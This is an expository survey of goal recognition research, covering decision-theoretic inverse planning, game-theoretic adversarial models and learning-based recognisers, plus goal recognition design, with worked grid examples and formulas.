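# Three approaches to goal recognition: decision-theoretic, game-theoretic and learning-based

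## What goal recognition is and how the three approaches divide

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour, given a list of candidate goals. The agent is called the actor, and the person or system inferring its goal is called the observer. For example, a household robot might work out which cupboard its owner is walking towards, or a guard might try to tell from an intruder's route which building the intruder means to attack. Tutoring software and dialogue systems also have to infer the goals of students and callers.

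Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology began studying the problem in the 1970s as part of plan recognition, in which the observer tries to reconstruct the actor's whole plan as well as its purpose. According to *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021), goal recognition has since become a major research subject of its own.

The methods fall roughly into three groups. Decision-theoretic methods model the actor as a planner who ignores the observer. Game-theoretic methods model the actor as an opponent who knows that someone may be watching. Learning-based methods build a model of the actor from recorded behaviour, or from trial and error in a simulator.

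### The problem

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal recognition problem by four parts: a model of the environment and the actions possible in it, an initial state, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. In the standard version, the observer has all four and must infer which candidate is the true goal. Some methods rank the candidates. Others compute a posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the observations so far. This also requires a prior, the probability of each goal before any observations. *Goal Recognition Control under Network Interdiction Using a Privacy Information Metric* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2019) includes the prior in its definition of the problem.

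*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem on a small grid, with rows A to E from top to bottom and columns 1 to 5. The actor starts in E3, can move one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and is heading for B1, A5 or C5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | goal |
| **B** | goal | | | | |
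| **C** | | | | | goal |
| **D** | | | | | |
| **E** | | | start | | |

The observer sees each move and knows the three candidate goals. The grid is small enough to work through by hand, but two of the goals are close together on the same side, so an actor can travel some way before the observer can tell which of the two it is heading for.

This statement leaves out some common assumptions. Most researchers assume that the true goal is on the list. If the actor is really going to D1, a posterior over B1, A5 and C5 will still add up to one, and the observer may become confident in a goal the actor never had. Researchers also tend to assume that the observer already sees actions or states. Turning raw sensor readings into actions is a separate field, activity recognition, so the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) leaves it out.

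Goal recognition problems also differ in the actor's attitude to being watched, for which Amado's survey uses three established terms. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer's efforts. In intended recognition, it knows of them and cooperates, and in obstructed recognition, it tries to frustrate them. Keyhole recognition is a common choice because the observer does not have to consider whether a step is meant to help or mislead. Serina, Chiari and colleagues wrote in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems* (2026) that systems that revise their answer after every action still generally assume an actor that is either unaware of the observer or helping.

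### Bayes' rule

Write G for a candidate goal and O for the observations so far. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all candidates G′ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so people often shorten the rule to "P(G | O) is proportional to P(O | G) P(G)". P(G) is the prior. P(O | G), the likelihood, is the probability that an actor with goal G would have behaved as observed. Some definitions omit the prior and use the goal with the highest likelihood, which is also the most probable goal when all goals have the same prior.

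The inferred goal depends mostly on the likelihood, as an example from *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) shows. A person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, one starting east and one starting north, but this person habitually goes north, through a park. Today the person sets off east.

Some invented numbers make the point. Let the two goals have a prior of 1/2 each. An observer who expects only an efficient route, with no preference among equally good ones, might give a start to the east a probability of 1/2 under either goal. The posterior then stays at 1/2 and the observer has learned nothing. Another observer has records of earlier walks, and they show that the person starts east on only one trip in ten to the store, against one in two to work. That observer's posterior for the workplace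 is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 5/6.

Both observers saw the same step and began with the same prior, so they differ only in P(O | G). If the walker knows about the records and wants to hide a trip to the store, they have a reason to start east to mislead an observer, and the figure of 5/6 is no longer reliable.

The three approaches differ mainly in how they obtain P(O | G), and then in what the observer does with the result.

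### Markov decision processes, policies and Q-functions

To calculate P(O | G), the observer needs a model of how someone with goal G acts. Many of the methods express this model with a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes acting under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). It usually also has a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

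On the grid, the states are the 25 cells and the actions are the four moves. Transitions are deterministic, so a move up from E3 always leads to D3. The reward depends on the goal. One simple option is to subtract one unit for every step until the actor reaches the goal, so the actor maximizes its reward by taking a shortest path. Each candidate goal then has its own reward function, and the observer considers three MDPs on the same grid.

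A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in every state. A policy for reaching C5 might give equal probability to "up" and "right" in every cell where both moves bring the actor closer. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

The Q-function measures how good a single action is. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy π afterwards. It satisfies

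Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where the outer sum runs over possible next states s′ and the inner one over the actions a′ available there. In words, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Q-functions are handy in goal recognition because they put all the actions in a state on one scale. The observer can convert that scale into probabilities, giving better actions a higher chance without ruling out worse ones.

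With one policy π<sub>G</sub> per candidate goal, the likelihood follows by multiplication. For a fully observed path with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …,

P(O | G) ∝ π<sub>G</sub>(a₁ | s₁) × π<sub>G</sub>(a₂ | s₂) × …

The transition probabilities belong in the product too, but they are the same for every goal and cancel in Bayes' rule.

This formula assumes that the actor's choice depends only on its present state, so it does not fit an actor that changes its behaviour as it learns about the observer. It also assumes that the choice involves some chance. If the policies are deterministic, each giving a single action probability one, then one unexpected step multiplies a goal's likelihood by zero and permanently eliminates that goal. Albrecht and Stone make the related point that a deterministic model cannot represent an agent that makes mistakes, as people do, or that randomises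 on purpose.

### Three ways to obtain the likelihood

Decision-theoretic researchers assume that a sensible actor pursues its goal efficiently. The observer can then infer the goal by working out which candidate would make the observed steps part of a good plan, a procedure called inverse planning. Planning researchers usually speak of "goal recognition as planning", and Amado's survey credits Ramírez and Geffner with laying its foundation in 2009. The observer needs only a description of the environment, with no record of the actor's past, and can handle a new candidate goal by planning for it. However, someone has to write that description, and the actor has to be roughly as efficient as the planner and unaffected by being observed.

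Game theorists reject the assumption that the actor is indifferent to being observed, wherever recognition has consequences for the actor. In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012), Lisý, Píbil and colleagues argued that an actor who tries to avoid detection should be modelled as playing a game with the observer. Ang and colleagues explain why with the example of an attacker whose target the defender will strengthen on recognising it. A shortest path may reveal the target too early, while a long detour gives the defender time to strengthen everything, so the attacker has to balance the two risks. An actor that considers how the observer will interpret and respond to its behaviour is a strategic actor. The observer can't specify the likelihood P(O | G) for such an actor in advance, because the actor's best behaviour depends on the observer's response, and the best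 response depends on the behaviour. The analyst therefore looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, and obtains P(O | G) as part of that solution.

In learning-based approaches, the observer learns its model instead of relying on a hand-written one, because experts are scarce, the rules of many environments are unknown, and people have habits that a cost function written in advance does not capture. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system that learns a utility function or a policy for each goal from past experience of pursuing it, and *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) uses deep neural networks for the same task. Elhadad and colleagues instead train one policy per goal to imitate recorded behaviour, which is how their observer learns about the park. The difference matters because learning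 does not by itself remove the assumption that the actor is efficient. A policy trained to collect as much reward as possible describes someone good at reaching the goal, whatever this particular actor's habits may be. Amado and colleagues report that methods trained on recorded plans often need a great deal of data, while those based on reinforcement learning need a simulator for training.

### Where the division comes from, and where it blurs

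The three-way division combines two distinctions. The first is whether the actor considers that the defender may see its steps. Ang and colleagues drew this distinction when they contrasted their games with earlier work that had "focused almost exclusively on decision-theoretic paradigms", in which the actor does not consider being seen. The second is where the observer's knowledge comes from. Amado and colleagues separate recognisers that depend on a predefined model from those that do not. By 2019 Luo and colleagues cited work of all three kinds, including Ang's games, a study of utility-maximising design, and studies that used inverse reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning.

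Because the contrasts are independent, the groups classify assumptions better than they classify methods. A hand-written model can describe an oblivious actor or a strategic one, and so can a learned model. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) places the inference of a hidden objective inside a zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss. Only one player knows the true objective, and the other has to infer it and act on it during play. *Recognition and interfere deceptive behavior based on inverse reinforcement learning* (Zeng and Xu, 2023) also combines a learned reward function with game theory, for actors that choose deceptive routes.

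Single methods also mix the approaches. Once Ang and colleagues hold the observer's strategy fixed, the attacker in their game faces an ordinary MDP. In *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025) compute the equilibria of their game by fictitious play, a procedure in which each simulated player learns the other's strategy from the frequency of its past choices. They therefore use learning to solve a game, but without any recorded human behaviour.

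### Redesign and response

Two other tasks often appear together with recognition. In goal recognition design, someone changes the environment before the actor enters it, for instance by blocking a few moves on the grid, so that the actor's path reveals its goal sooner. The designer infers nothing about any particular actor. Designers can also have other aims, such as helping an actor whose interests they share to collect more reward.

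Response is what the observer does about the goal. Albrecht and Stone separate response from prediction. They define a model of an agent as a function from past interaction to a prediction, and treat its use in decisions as a further step. Zeng and Xu (2018) built a system along these lines, in which a goal recogniser uses a learned model of the actor and its output guides the choice of which roads to obstruct. In Ang's game the steps merge, since the observer chooses a target to protect at every turn and never has to report a posterior.

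The merger changes what counts as a good answer. An observer who only has to name the goal does best to wait for more evidence, but a defender who waits may identify the target too late to protect it. Bernardini and colleagues study this trade-off. The defender also sometimes needs less information than the observer. If one patrol covers both A5 and C5, telling those two goals apart doesn't help the defender, even if it would greatly improve the posterior.

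## Recognising a goal by asking which plan makes sense

Early recognition systems relied on a plan library, a hand-written collection of the ways people pursue each goal. The system compared the actions it observed with the plans in the library and reported the goal of the closest match. Libraries take a lot of work to write, and for some tasks a complete one is impossible. For example, there are practically endless routes across a city. Libraries also work poorly when a person pursues two goals at once, because separate plans for making coffee and printing an article do not show how someone would sensibly do both in one trip.

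Decision-theoretic researchers assume that the actor is efficient instead of using a plan library. A planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions from a given situation to a given goal, can then produce sensible plans on demand. Researchers don't have to add separate entries for combined goals, and any improvement in planners also improves recognition.

### Testing goals with a planner

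Ramírez and Geffner (2009) formalised this idea in *Plan Recognition as Planning*. They describe the environment as a list of facts, each true or false, and a list of actions. Each action has a cost, some facts it requires and some facts it changes. A plan fits the observations if it contains the observed actions in the observed order. It may include other actions in between, which allows for actions the observer missed. They keep a candidate goal if at least one of the plans that achieve it at the lowest total cost fits the observations.

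An ordinary planner doesn't accept observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner translate them into goals. For every observed action they add a marker fact, which becomes true only when the actor performs that action after the earlier observed ones. The planner then searches for a lowest-cost plan that achieves goal G and a lowest-cost plan that achieves G and all the markers. If the two plans have the same cost, the observations fit an efficient pursuit of G.

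In one example, an actor is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T. The minimum plan cost is 14 for each word. When markers are added to require the plan to include these observed actions, the minimum stays at 14 only for "tray", which rules out the other two words.

*Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016; written in 2009) showed that a plan library can be translated into a planning problem, so the planning formulation also covers the older library-based one. Some researchers still want the structure a library provides. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) uses hierarchical task networks, which prescribe how to break a large task into smaller ones, and calls a planner once for each candidate.

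The 2009 test either keeps a goal or eliminates it permanently. In the running grid example, the actor starts in E3 and is heading for B1, A5 or C5. A first step left to E2 eliminates A5 and C5, because no shortest path to either starts with that step. The test would therefore never correctly identify the goal of an actor who stepped left only to avoid a puddle on the way to A5.

### From extra cost to a probability

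The obvious repair is to measure how inefficient the observed steps would be for each goal. Let c(G) be the cost of the cheapest plan for G, and c(G, O) the cost of the cheapest plan that also fits the observations O. The difference is the extra cost. Ramírez and Geffner suggested at the end of their 2009 paper that it could serve as a weight, with a higher extra cost making a goal less probable. A simple formula that does this is

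P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β × [c(G, O) − c(G)]),

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. With β = 1 and equal priors, the step left to E2 gives these results:

| Goal | Cheapest path from E3 | Cheapest path through E2 | Extra cost | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| A5 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| C5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.11 |

(The posteriors add up to slightly more than one because of rounding.) B1 is now the most likely goal, but the other two remain possible. If the actor instead moves up to D3, the extra cost is 0 for all three goals, so each posterior stays at 1/3 and the observer learns nothing.

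Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), chose a different comparison. They set the cheapest plan that fits the observations against the cheapest plan that does not fit them, whose cost is c(G, not O). They give the two possibilities weights of exp(−β c(G, O)) and exp(−β c(G, not O)), and scale the weights to add up to one. The likelihood is therefore

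P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), with Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

After the step left, Δ is 0 for B1 and 2 for the other goals. The likelihoods are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.12, and the posteriors are 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The ranking is the same as before, but the observer is less confident. B1's likelihood is only 0.50 because an efficient actor heading there could just as well have started upwards.

The choice of comparison matters more when a goal has only one shortest route. If we add a fourth candidate goal at B3, directly above the start, and the actor moves up, the extra cost is 0 for all four goals, so the simple formula rates them equally. But an actor going to B3 who avoids that first step needs five moves instead of three, so Δ is −2 for B3 and 0 for the rest. The 2010 formula therefore gives B3 a posterior of 0.37 and the others 0.21 each. Ramírez and Geffner used a similar example to support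 their version, arguing that the goal straight ahead predicts the observation better than the other goals do.

Both formulas use only the cost of the best plan, not the number of plans that share that cost. With the original three goals, 6 of the 10 shortest paths to B1 begin with a move up, as do 10 of the 15 to A5 and 3 of the 6 to C5. If the actor picked among shortest paths at random, a move up would give posteriors of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, so it would provide a little information after all. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plan that fits the observations differs in cost from the best plan that doesn't. On an open grid, these two costs are often equal.

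The main example in the 2010 paper is an 11-by-11 grid with six goals, where the actor wanders before reaching goal E. No shortest path to any goal fits the whole walk, so the 2009 test would reject all six. Under the 2010 formula, goals A, B and C are the most probable at first, then C and D, and by the eleventh step E alone is the most probable.

They also tested the method in six domains, from package deliveries to attacks on computer servers. In each problem they hid a goal, generated a plan for it and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions. In the hardest domain, spelling one of 20 words with blocks, every problem required 40 planner runs. With half the actions visible, the recogniser took about 24 minutes using an optimal planner, and the hidden word was always among the goals it rated most likely. Using a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the recogniser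 took 53 seconds and included the hidden word in 54% of cases. On the server attacks, the recogniser with the fast planner always included the true goal and took at most six seconds.

These scores show that the method works when its assumption holds. In four of the six domains the hidden plans were optimal, so the simulated actors behaved as the recogniser expected. The simulated hackers did not try to mislead anyone either. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, most later researchers tested their systems on variations of Ramírez and Geffner's data, so the same limitation has persisted. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) proposes building test sets with planners that return several good plans for a problem instead of one.

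### The cost of calling the planner

Running the planner twice per goal is tolerable when the observer analyses a finished recording, but during live observation the posterior needs updating after every step. Meneguzzi and Pereira put the total for the 2010 method at twice the number of goals times the number of observations, or 36 runs for three goals and six steps. For robots, the individual runs are also slow. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) reports that finding collision-free paths that respect a robot's dynamics can take many minutes for a single observation and goal.

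Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, argue that much of this computation is unnecessary. They keep the 2010 formula but replace c(G, not O) with c(G), the lowest cost of any plan for G, whether or not it fits the observations. This cost does not depend on the observations, so the observer can calculate it once per goal, before the actor arrives. Masters and Sardina prove that the two versions agree exactly unless every lowest-cost plan for a goal fits the observations, as with B3 above. Even then, the ranking of the goals stays the same if the observed steps would be inefficient for every other goal. In path-finding problems, their version took less than half the time.

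Route-finding problems need even less computation. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it does not affect the ranking. To rank the goals, the observer needs only the cost from the actor's current position to each goal, minus the cost from its starting point to that goal. Masters and Sardina give the example of an airport, where security staff could calculate these costs in advance for every entrance and gate. They could then rank a passenger's possible gates from a single sighting, without following the passenger through the airport.

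This result holds only for navigation in a known, unchanging environment where the observer sees the actor's position. In other planning problems, a common shortcut is to count landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. A goal scores higher the more of its landmarks the actor has achieved. The observer does not have to assume that the actor is efficient, and because achieved landmarks only accumulate, accuracy tends to rise steadily with each observation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models that do the same task without a planner against this steady rise.

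### The noisily rational actor

Psychologists developed a similar method to explain how people infer each other's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people have an intuitive model of how a rational agent plans, and use it with Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions. They called this Bayesian inverse planning.

Their actor moves through a Markov decision process in which every step costs something until it reaches its goal. It usually chooses good actions, but not always:

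P(a | s, G) ∝ exp(β Q<sub>G</sub>(s, a)).

Here Q<sub>G</sub>(s, a) is the negative of the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then continuing efficiently to G. This model describes a noisily rational actor, also called Boltzmann-rational because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of a perfect planner. As before, the observer multiplies the probabilities along the path to obtain P(O | G).

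On the running grid with β = 1, a first step left again gives posteriors of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The result depends heavily on β, with the posterior for B1 at 0.58 when β = 0.5 and 0.96 when β = 2. With B3 added and a first step up, B3 has a posterior of 0.36, close to the 0.37 from the 2010 formula, because up is the only efficient move for that goal. The method requires a Q-value for every state, action and goal. As Ramírez and Geffner point out, the observer also has to see every step from the start.

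Baker and colleagues tested the model against human judgements. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares, with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times and then predicted its route from a new starting place.

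The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. The table shows the correlation of each with people's average ratings, cross-validated so that models with more parameters have no unfair advantage.

| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
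| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse planning model fits people's judgements very well in each experiment, though which model is best varies. In the first experiment, it fits only very slightly better than the simple rule. The two differ mainly on clips in which the last few moves suited goals A and B equally. If the alien had gone round the wall although there was a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. Inverse planning accounts for this, but the simple rule doesn't because it ignores everything before the last move.

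The version with one fixed goal, which is the closest to standard goal recognition, came last or joint last in all three experiments. It could treat a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. With a low β, each step changed its estimate of the goal only slightly. An observer of real people may therefore need to allow for errands and changes of mind. The experiments can't show how accurate inverse planning is, because they measured agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the goals of real actors.

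*Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised the goal of a very inefficient motion quickly and correctly, but took longer over optimal motions. The quick responses are harder to reconcile with the idea that people recognise goals by expecting efficiency. The slow responses are easy to explain, because an optimal path to one goal can also be efficient for another. On the grid, an actor can walk all four steps to C5 without making a move that would be inefficient for A5, so a planner-based observer would also have to wait. Designers of environments try to shorten such shared stretches.

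This matters for systems that use a recogniser in place of a person. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes such a system for actors whose goals should be clear to observers. It runs planner-based goal recognition on a plan to predict what an observer would infer. To represent observers who notice less, it leaves out some of the plan's actions. If people interpret inefficient motions better than the recogniser does, the actor may choose the wrong plan.

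### Actors and observers with incomplete information

So far the actor has known everything about its surroundings. Someone searching for keys does not, and a search can look inefficient to an observer who knows where the keys are. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), extended the method to such cases. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the actor cannot see the true state. It has a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and updates it with what it perceives after each action. The noisily rational actor now chooses according to its belief:

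P(a | b, G) ∝ exp(−β Q<sub>G</sub>(b, a)),

where Q<sub>G</sub>(b, a) is the expected cost of reaching G after taking action a with belief b. The minus sign appears because this Q is a cost.

In the paper's example, a man searches three drawers for item A, item B or both, with priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is in drawer 1 with probability 0.1, in drawer 2 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 3 with probability 0.3. The man overlooks an item in an open drawer one time in five. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Going back makes sense if he wants A and did not see it in drawer 1 the first time or in drawer 2, though a man who knew the contents of the drawers would have no reason to do so. The posteriors are 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both.

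The observer does not know what the man saw in each drawer and may have missed some of his actions, so Ramírez and Geffner simulate many complete searches for each goal, drawing actions from the formula above and perceptions from the POMDP. P(O | G) is the share of simulated searches for G that contain the observed actions in the right order. They tested this on the drawers, an office and a kitchen with 69,120 states, using 10,000 simulations per goal. When the observer saw 30% of the actions, the true goal was among the most likely in 77% of the drawer problems, 73% of the kitchen problems and all of the office problems. When the observer saw 70%, the figures were 93%, 95% and 100%. Each problem took between 25 and 95 seconds.

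The actor and the observer shared one model in these tests. The observer knew the probability the man gave each drawer, but in practice it would have to guess. Ramírez and Geffner suggest giving the observer several possible starting beliefs, each with a probability, but leave open what to do when the two models really differ.

Wrong observations harm goal recognition more than missing ones. Suppose the actor on the grid is heading for B1 and a faulty sensor reports a first step right, to E4. Every plan that fits the observations must now include that step, which makes the route to B1 two moves longer but doesn't lengthen the routes to A5 or C5. After this one report, the simple formula gives B1 a probability of 0.06. One remedy in the 2011 paper is to model the sensor by assigning a probability to each report given what the actor really did. Another, which Meneguzzi and Pereira credit to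 Sohrabi and colleagues (2016), is to let a plan leave some observations unexplained, while favouring plans that have a low total action cost and explain more of the observations.

An observer might avoid some of these gaps by moving to get a better view. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that the observer cannot change position to recognise the goal sooner.

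### Actors who plan badly

The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but it makes the probability of a bad move depend only on how much worse the move is than the alternatives, not on how hard the mistake was to foresee. People tend to make mistakes where planning is difficult. A walker in a maze may follow a promising corridor for a long way before finding that it is a dead end. A model that assumes perfect foresight treats every step down the corridor as a new and serious mistake, so the observer may rule out the true goal because the walker took the obvious route towards it.

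The 2010 formula also handles general inefficiency badly. Suppose the actor on the grid paces from E3 to E2 and back five times, then steps left once more. The extra costs are now 10 for B1 and 12 for each of the others. A sensible observer would begin to doubt that this actor cares about efficiency, but the formula raises the posterior for B1 from 0.68 after a single step left to 0.79 after the whole sequence.

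Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that leading systems give counter-intuitive results even for slightly inefficient actors, though the effect may be noticeable only when the actor is very inefficient. They introduced a measure of how rational the actor's behaviour has been and a formula that lowers the observer's confidence as that measure falls, and extended the work in *Expecting the unexpected*. Lowering confidence is safer, but it does not help the observer distinguish a confused actor from one deliberately taking a misleading route.

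## Changing the environment so that goals show sooner

When efficient routes to two goals overlap, as those to A5 and C5 do on the example grid, the ambiguity comes from the layout, so a better planner doesn't help the observer. In goal recognition design (GRD), a designer therefore changes the layout before the actor arrives.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem with the example of an airport hall. Passengers enter at one end and walk to the domestic gates on one side or the international gates on the other. They can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes them turn at once, without lengthening either route.

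The designer starts with a model of the environment, an initial state and a list of candidate goals, but no observations. In the 2014 version, the designer can only remove actions, and the lowest plan cost for each goal must stay the same. This condition protects actors from longer routes but, unlike in equi-reward utility-maximising design, the designer doesn't try to make them better off. The designer looks for the removals that minimise worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the maximum number of steps an actor can take before its goal must become clear. If several sets of removals do equally well, the designer prefers the smallest.

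To simplify the problem, Keren and colleagues assumed that actors follow optimal plans, that actions always have the expected outcome, and that both the actor and the observer see everything.

### Worst-case distinctiveness on the grid

Write Π*(G) for the set of all lowest-cost plans for goal G. A sequence of actions π is non-distinctive if it is the beginning of a plan in Π*(G′) and also of a plan in Π*(G″), where G′ and G″ are different candidate goals. If every action costs one unit, then

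wcd = max |π|, taken over all non-distinctive sequences π,

where |π| is the number of actions in the sequence. Once an optimal actor has taken more than wcd steps, only one goal can explain them. The measure also describes how hard an existing environment is for a recogniser. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a recogniser for robots and other moving agents, uses a large wcd to characterise places where the best routes to different goals share a long first stretch.

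On the example grid, the longest shared stretch is the whole route to C5, because C5 lies on a shortest path to A5. The wcd is therefore 4. Ang and colleagues reduce it to 2 by blocking three actions: up from E3, right from C4 and up from C5.

| Pair of goals | Longest shared stretch before | After the three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A5 and C5 | 4 (up, up, right, right) | 2 (right, up) |
| B1 and A5 | 3 (up, up, up) | 0 |
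| B1 and C5 | 2 (up, up) | 0 |

Blocking the upward move from E3 forces an actor going to B1 to start left and the others to start right. The block above C5 keeps shortest paths to A5 from passing through C5. That block alone would leave a wcd of 3, since actors going to C5 or A5 could still walk to C4. With the move right from C4 blocked as well, the two part at D4, where an actor going to C5 turns right and one going to A5 continues upwards. The shortest paths still take 5, 6 and 4 steps.

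More blocks could reduce the wcd to 0. For example, the designer could block the moves up and left from D3, right from D4, right from C4, up from E4 and up from C5. An efficient actor's first move would then have to be left for B1, up for A5 and right for C5. That takes six blocks instead of three, and designers often have a limited budget.

The guarantee also depends on how the observer recognises goals. It holds for an observer who permanently eliminates a goal once the actor's steps no longer fit an efficient plan, as in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) point out in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* that it doesn't carry over to Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula. An observer who picks the highest-scoring goal under that formula may settle on one goal and later become unsure again.

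### Planning for two goals at once

The designer could calculate wcd by listing every shortest path to every goal, but large problems have too many paths to list. Keren and colleagues instead turned the calculation into an ordinary planning problem, a method they call latest-split.

The wcd for a pair of goals can be found by planning for two actors who start in the same place, each with one of the goals. They must move together until they split, and then each moves alone. A joint move has a slightly lower cost than the same move made separately by both, so the lowest-cost plan keeps them together for as long as possible. The wcd is the number of joint moves before the split.

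The discount has to be small enough that neither actor takes a detour just to stay with the other. In the example code from the tutorial *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren and Yeoh, 2019), a separate move costs 10,000 and a joint move costs 19,980 for the two actors combined. If the actors on the running grid are heading to A5 and C5, their four joint moves cost 79,920. The actor going to A5 then needs two more moves alone, which brings the total to 99,920, compared with 100,000 if they split at the start. Any detour would add at least 10,000, far more than the discounts could save.

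With more than two goals, the designer repeats the calculation for every pair and takes the largest result, so three goals need three planner runs. This works because a sequence that is ambiguous among several goals is also ambiguous between two of them.

### Searching for the best changes

The designer must then choose what to change. The simplest search tries each change on its own, then every pair, and so on. The grid in the running example has 80 possible moves, counting each direction separately, so there are 85,400 ways to block one, two or three of them. Each would require a new wcd calculation.

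Keren and colleagues reduce the work by reusing the plans from the wcd calculation. A change that affects neither of the two plans that share the longest stretch leaves that stretch in place, so it can't lower the wcd. On the unmodified grid, the two plans for A5 and C5 contain six distinct moves in total, so the search needs to consider six first changes instead of 80. After each change, it calculates a new pair of plans and repeats the process.

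This shortcut can't miss the best solution if three conditions hold. The order of the changes must not matter, adding changes to a forbidden set must not make it allowed, and no change may create a new ambiguous path. The rule that the shortest path to each goal must stay the same length helps with the last condition. Without it, the designer could block every shortest path to a goal, and the longer paths that then became the best ones might overlap with paths to other goals.

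In the 2019 experiments, the shortcut helped most in problems about an astronaut's maintenance tasks aboard a spacecraft. With all actions visible, the full search finished 120 problems within its time limit with the shortcut and 60 without it. On the problems that both versions solved, the shortcut reduced the average number of combinations of changes examined from 40 to 8.

With a budget of four changes and all actions visible, the redesigns lowered the wcd in 82% of the grid problems, by an average of 1.3 steps from a starting average of about 10. The researchers also allowed changes that force actions into a particular order, such as making a passenger collect a key before going further. In the intrusion-detection and spacecraft problems, neither removing nor ordering actions lowered the wcd.

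### Inefficient actors and hidden actions

Keren and colleagues relaxed the assumption that actors are optimal by letting an actor with goal G follow any plan whose cost exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount θ. These plans replace the set Π*(G) in the definition of wcd, which is otherwise unchanged.

Allowing the actor a few extra steps can undo much of the benefit of a redesign. If the actor on the running grid can take up to two extra steps, the three blocks reduce the wcd only from 6 to 5. For example, the actor can go right, up three times and then left to B3, and still reach B1 in a total of 7 steps or A5 in 8, both within the allowance. In the airport hall, the single barrier is no longer enough when passengers can take two extra steps, and the designer needs three barriers to restore a wcd of 0. In the 2019 intrusion-detection problems, the average wcd rose from 1.1 for optimal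 actors to 4.9 for actors allowed three extra steps.

The allowance covers careless actors and those who use their extra steps to imitate someone with another goal. However, the designer has to choose θ in advance. The model also treats an efficient plan and one with two wasted steps as equally possible, without assigning a probability to either.

When the observer cannot see every action, the actor's goal may stay hidden even if its behaviour fits only that goal. Keren and colleagues describe the sensors by listing the signals each action may produce, which can include no signal at all. A path is then non-distinctive if it may produce a sequence of signals that a path to another goal could also produce. With a sensor missing on the international side of the airport hall, the wcd rises from 4 to 5, because a passenger can turn that way unnoticed.

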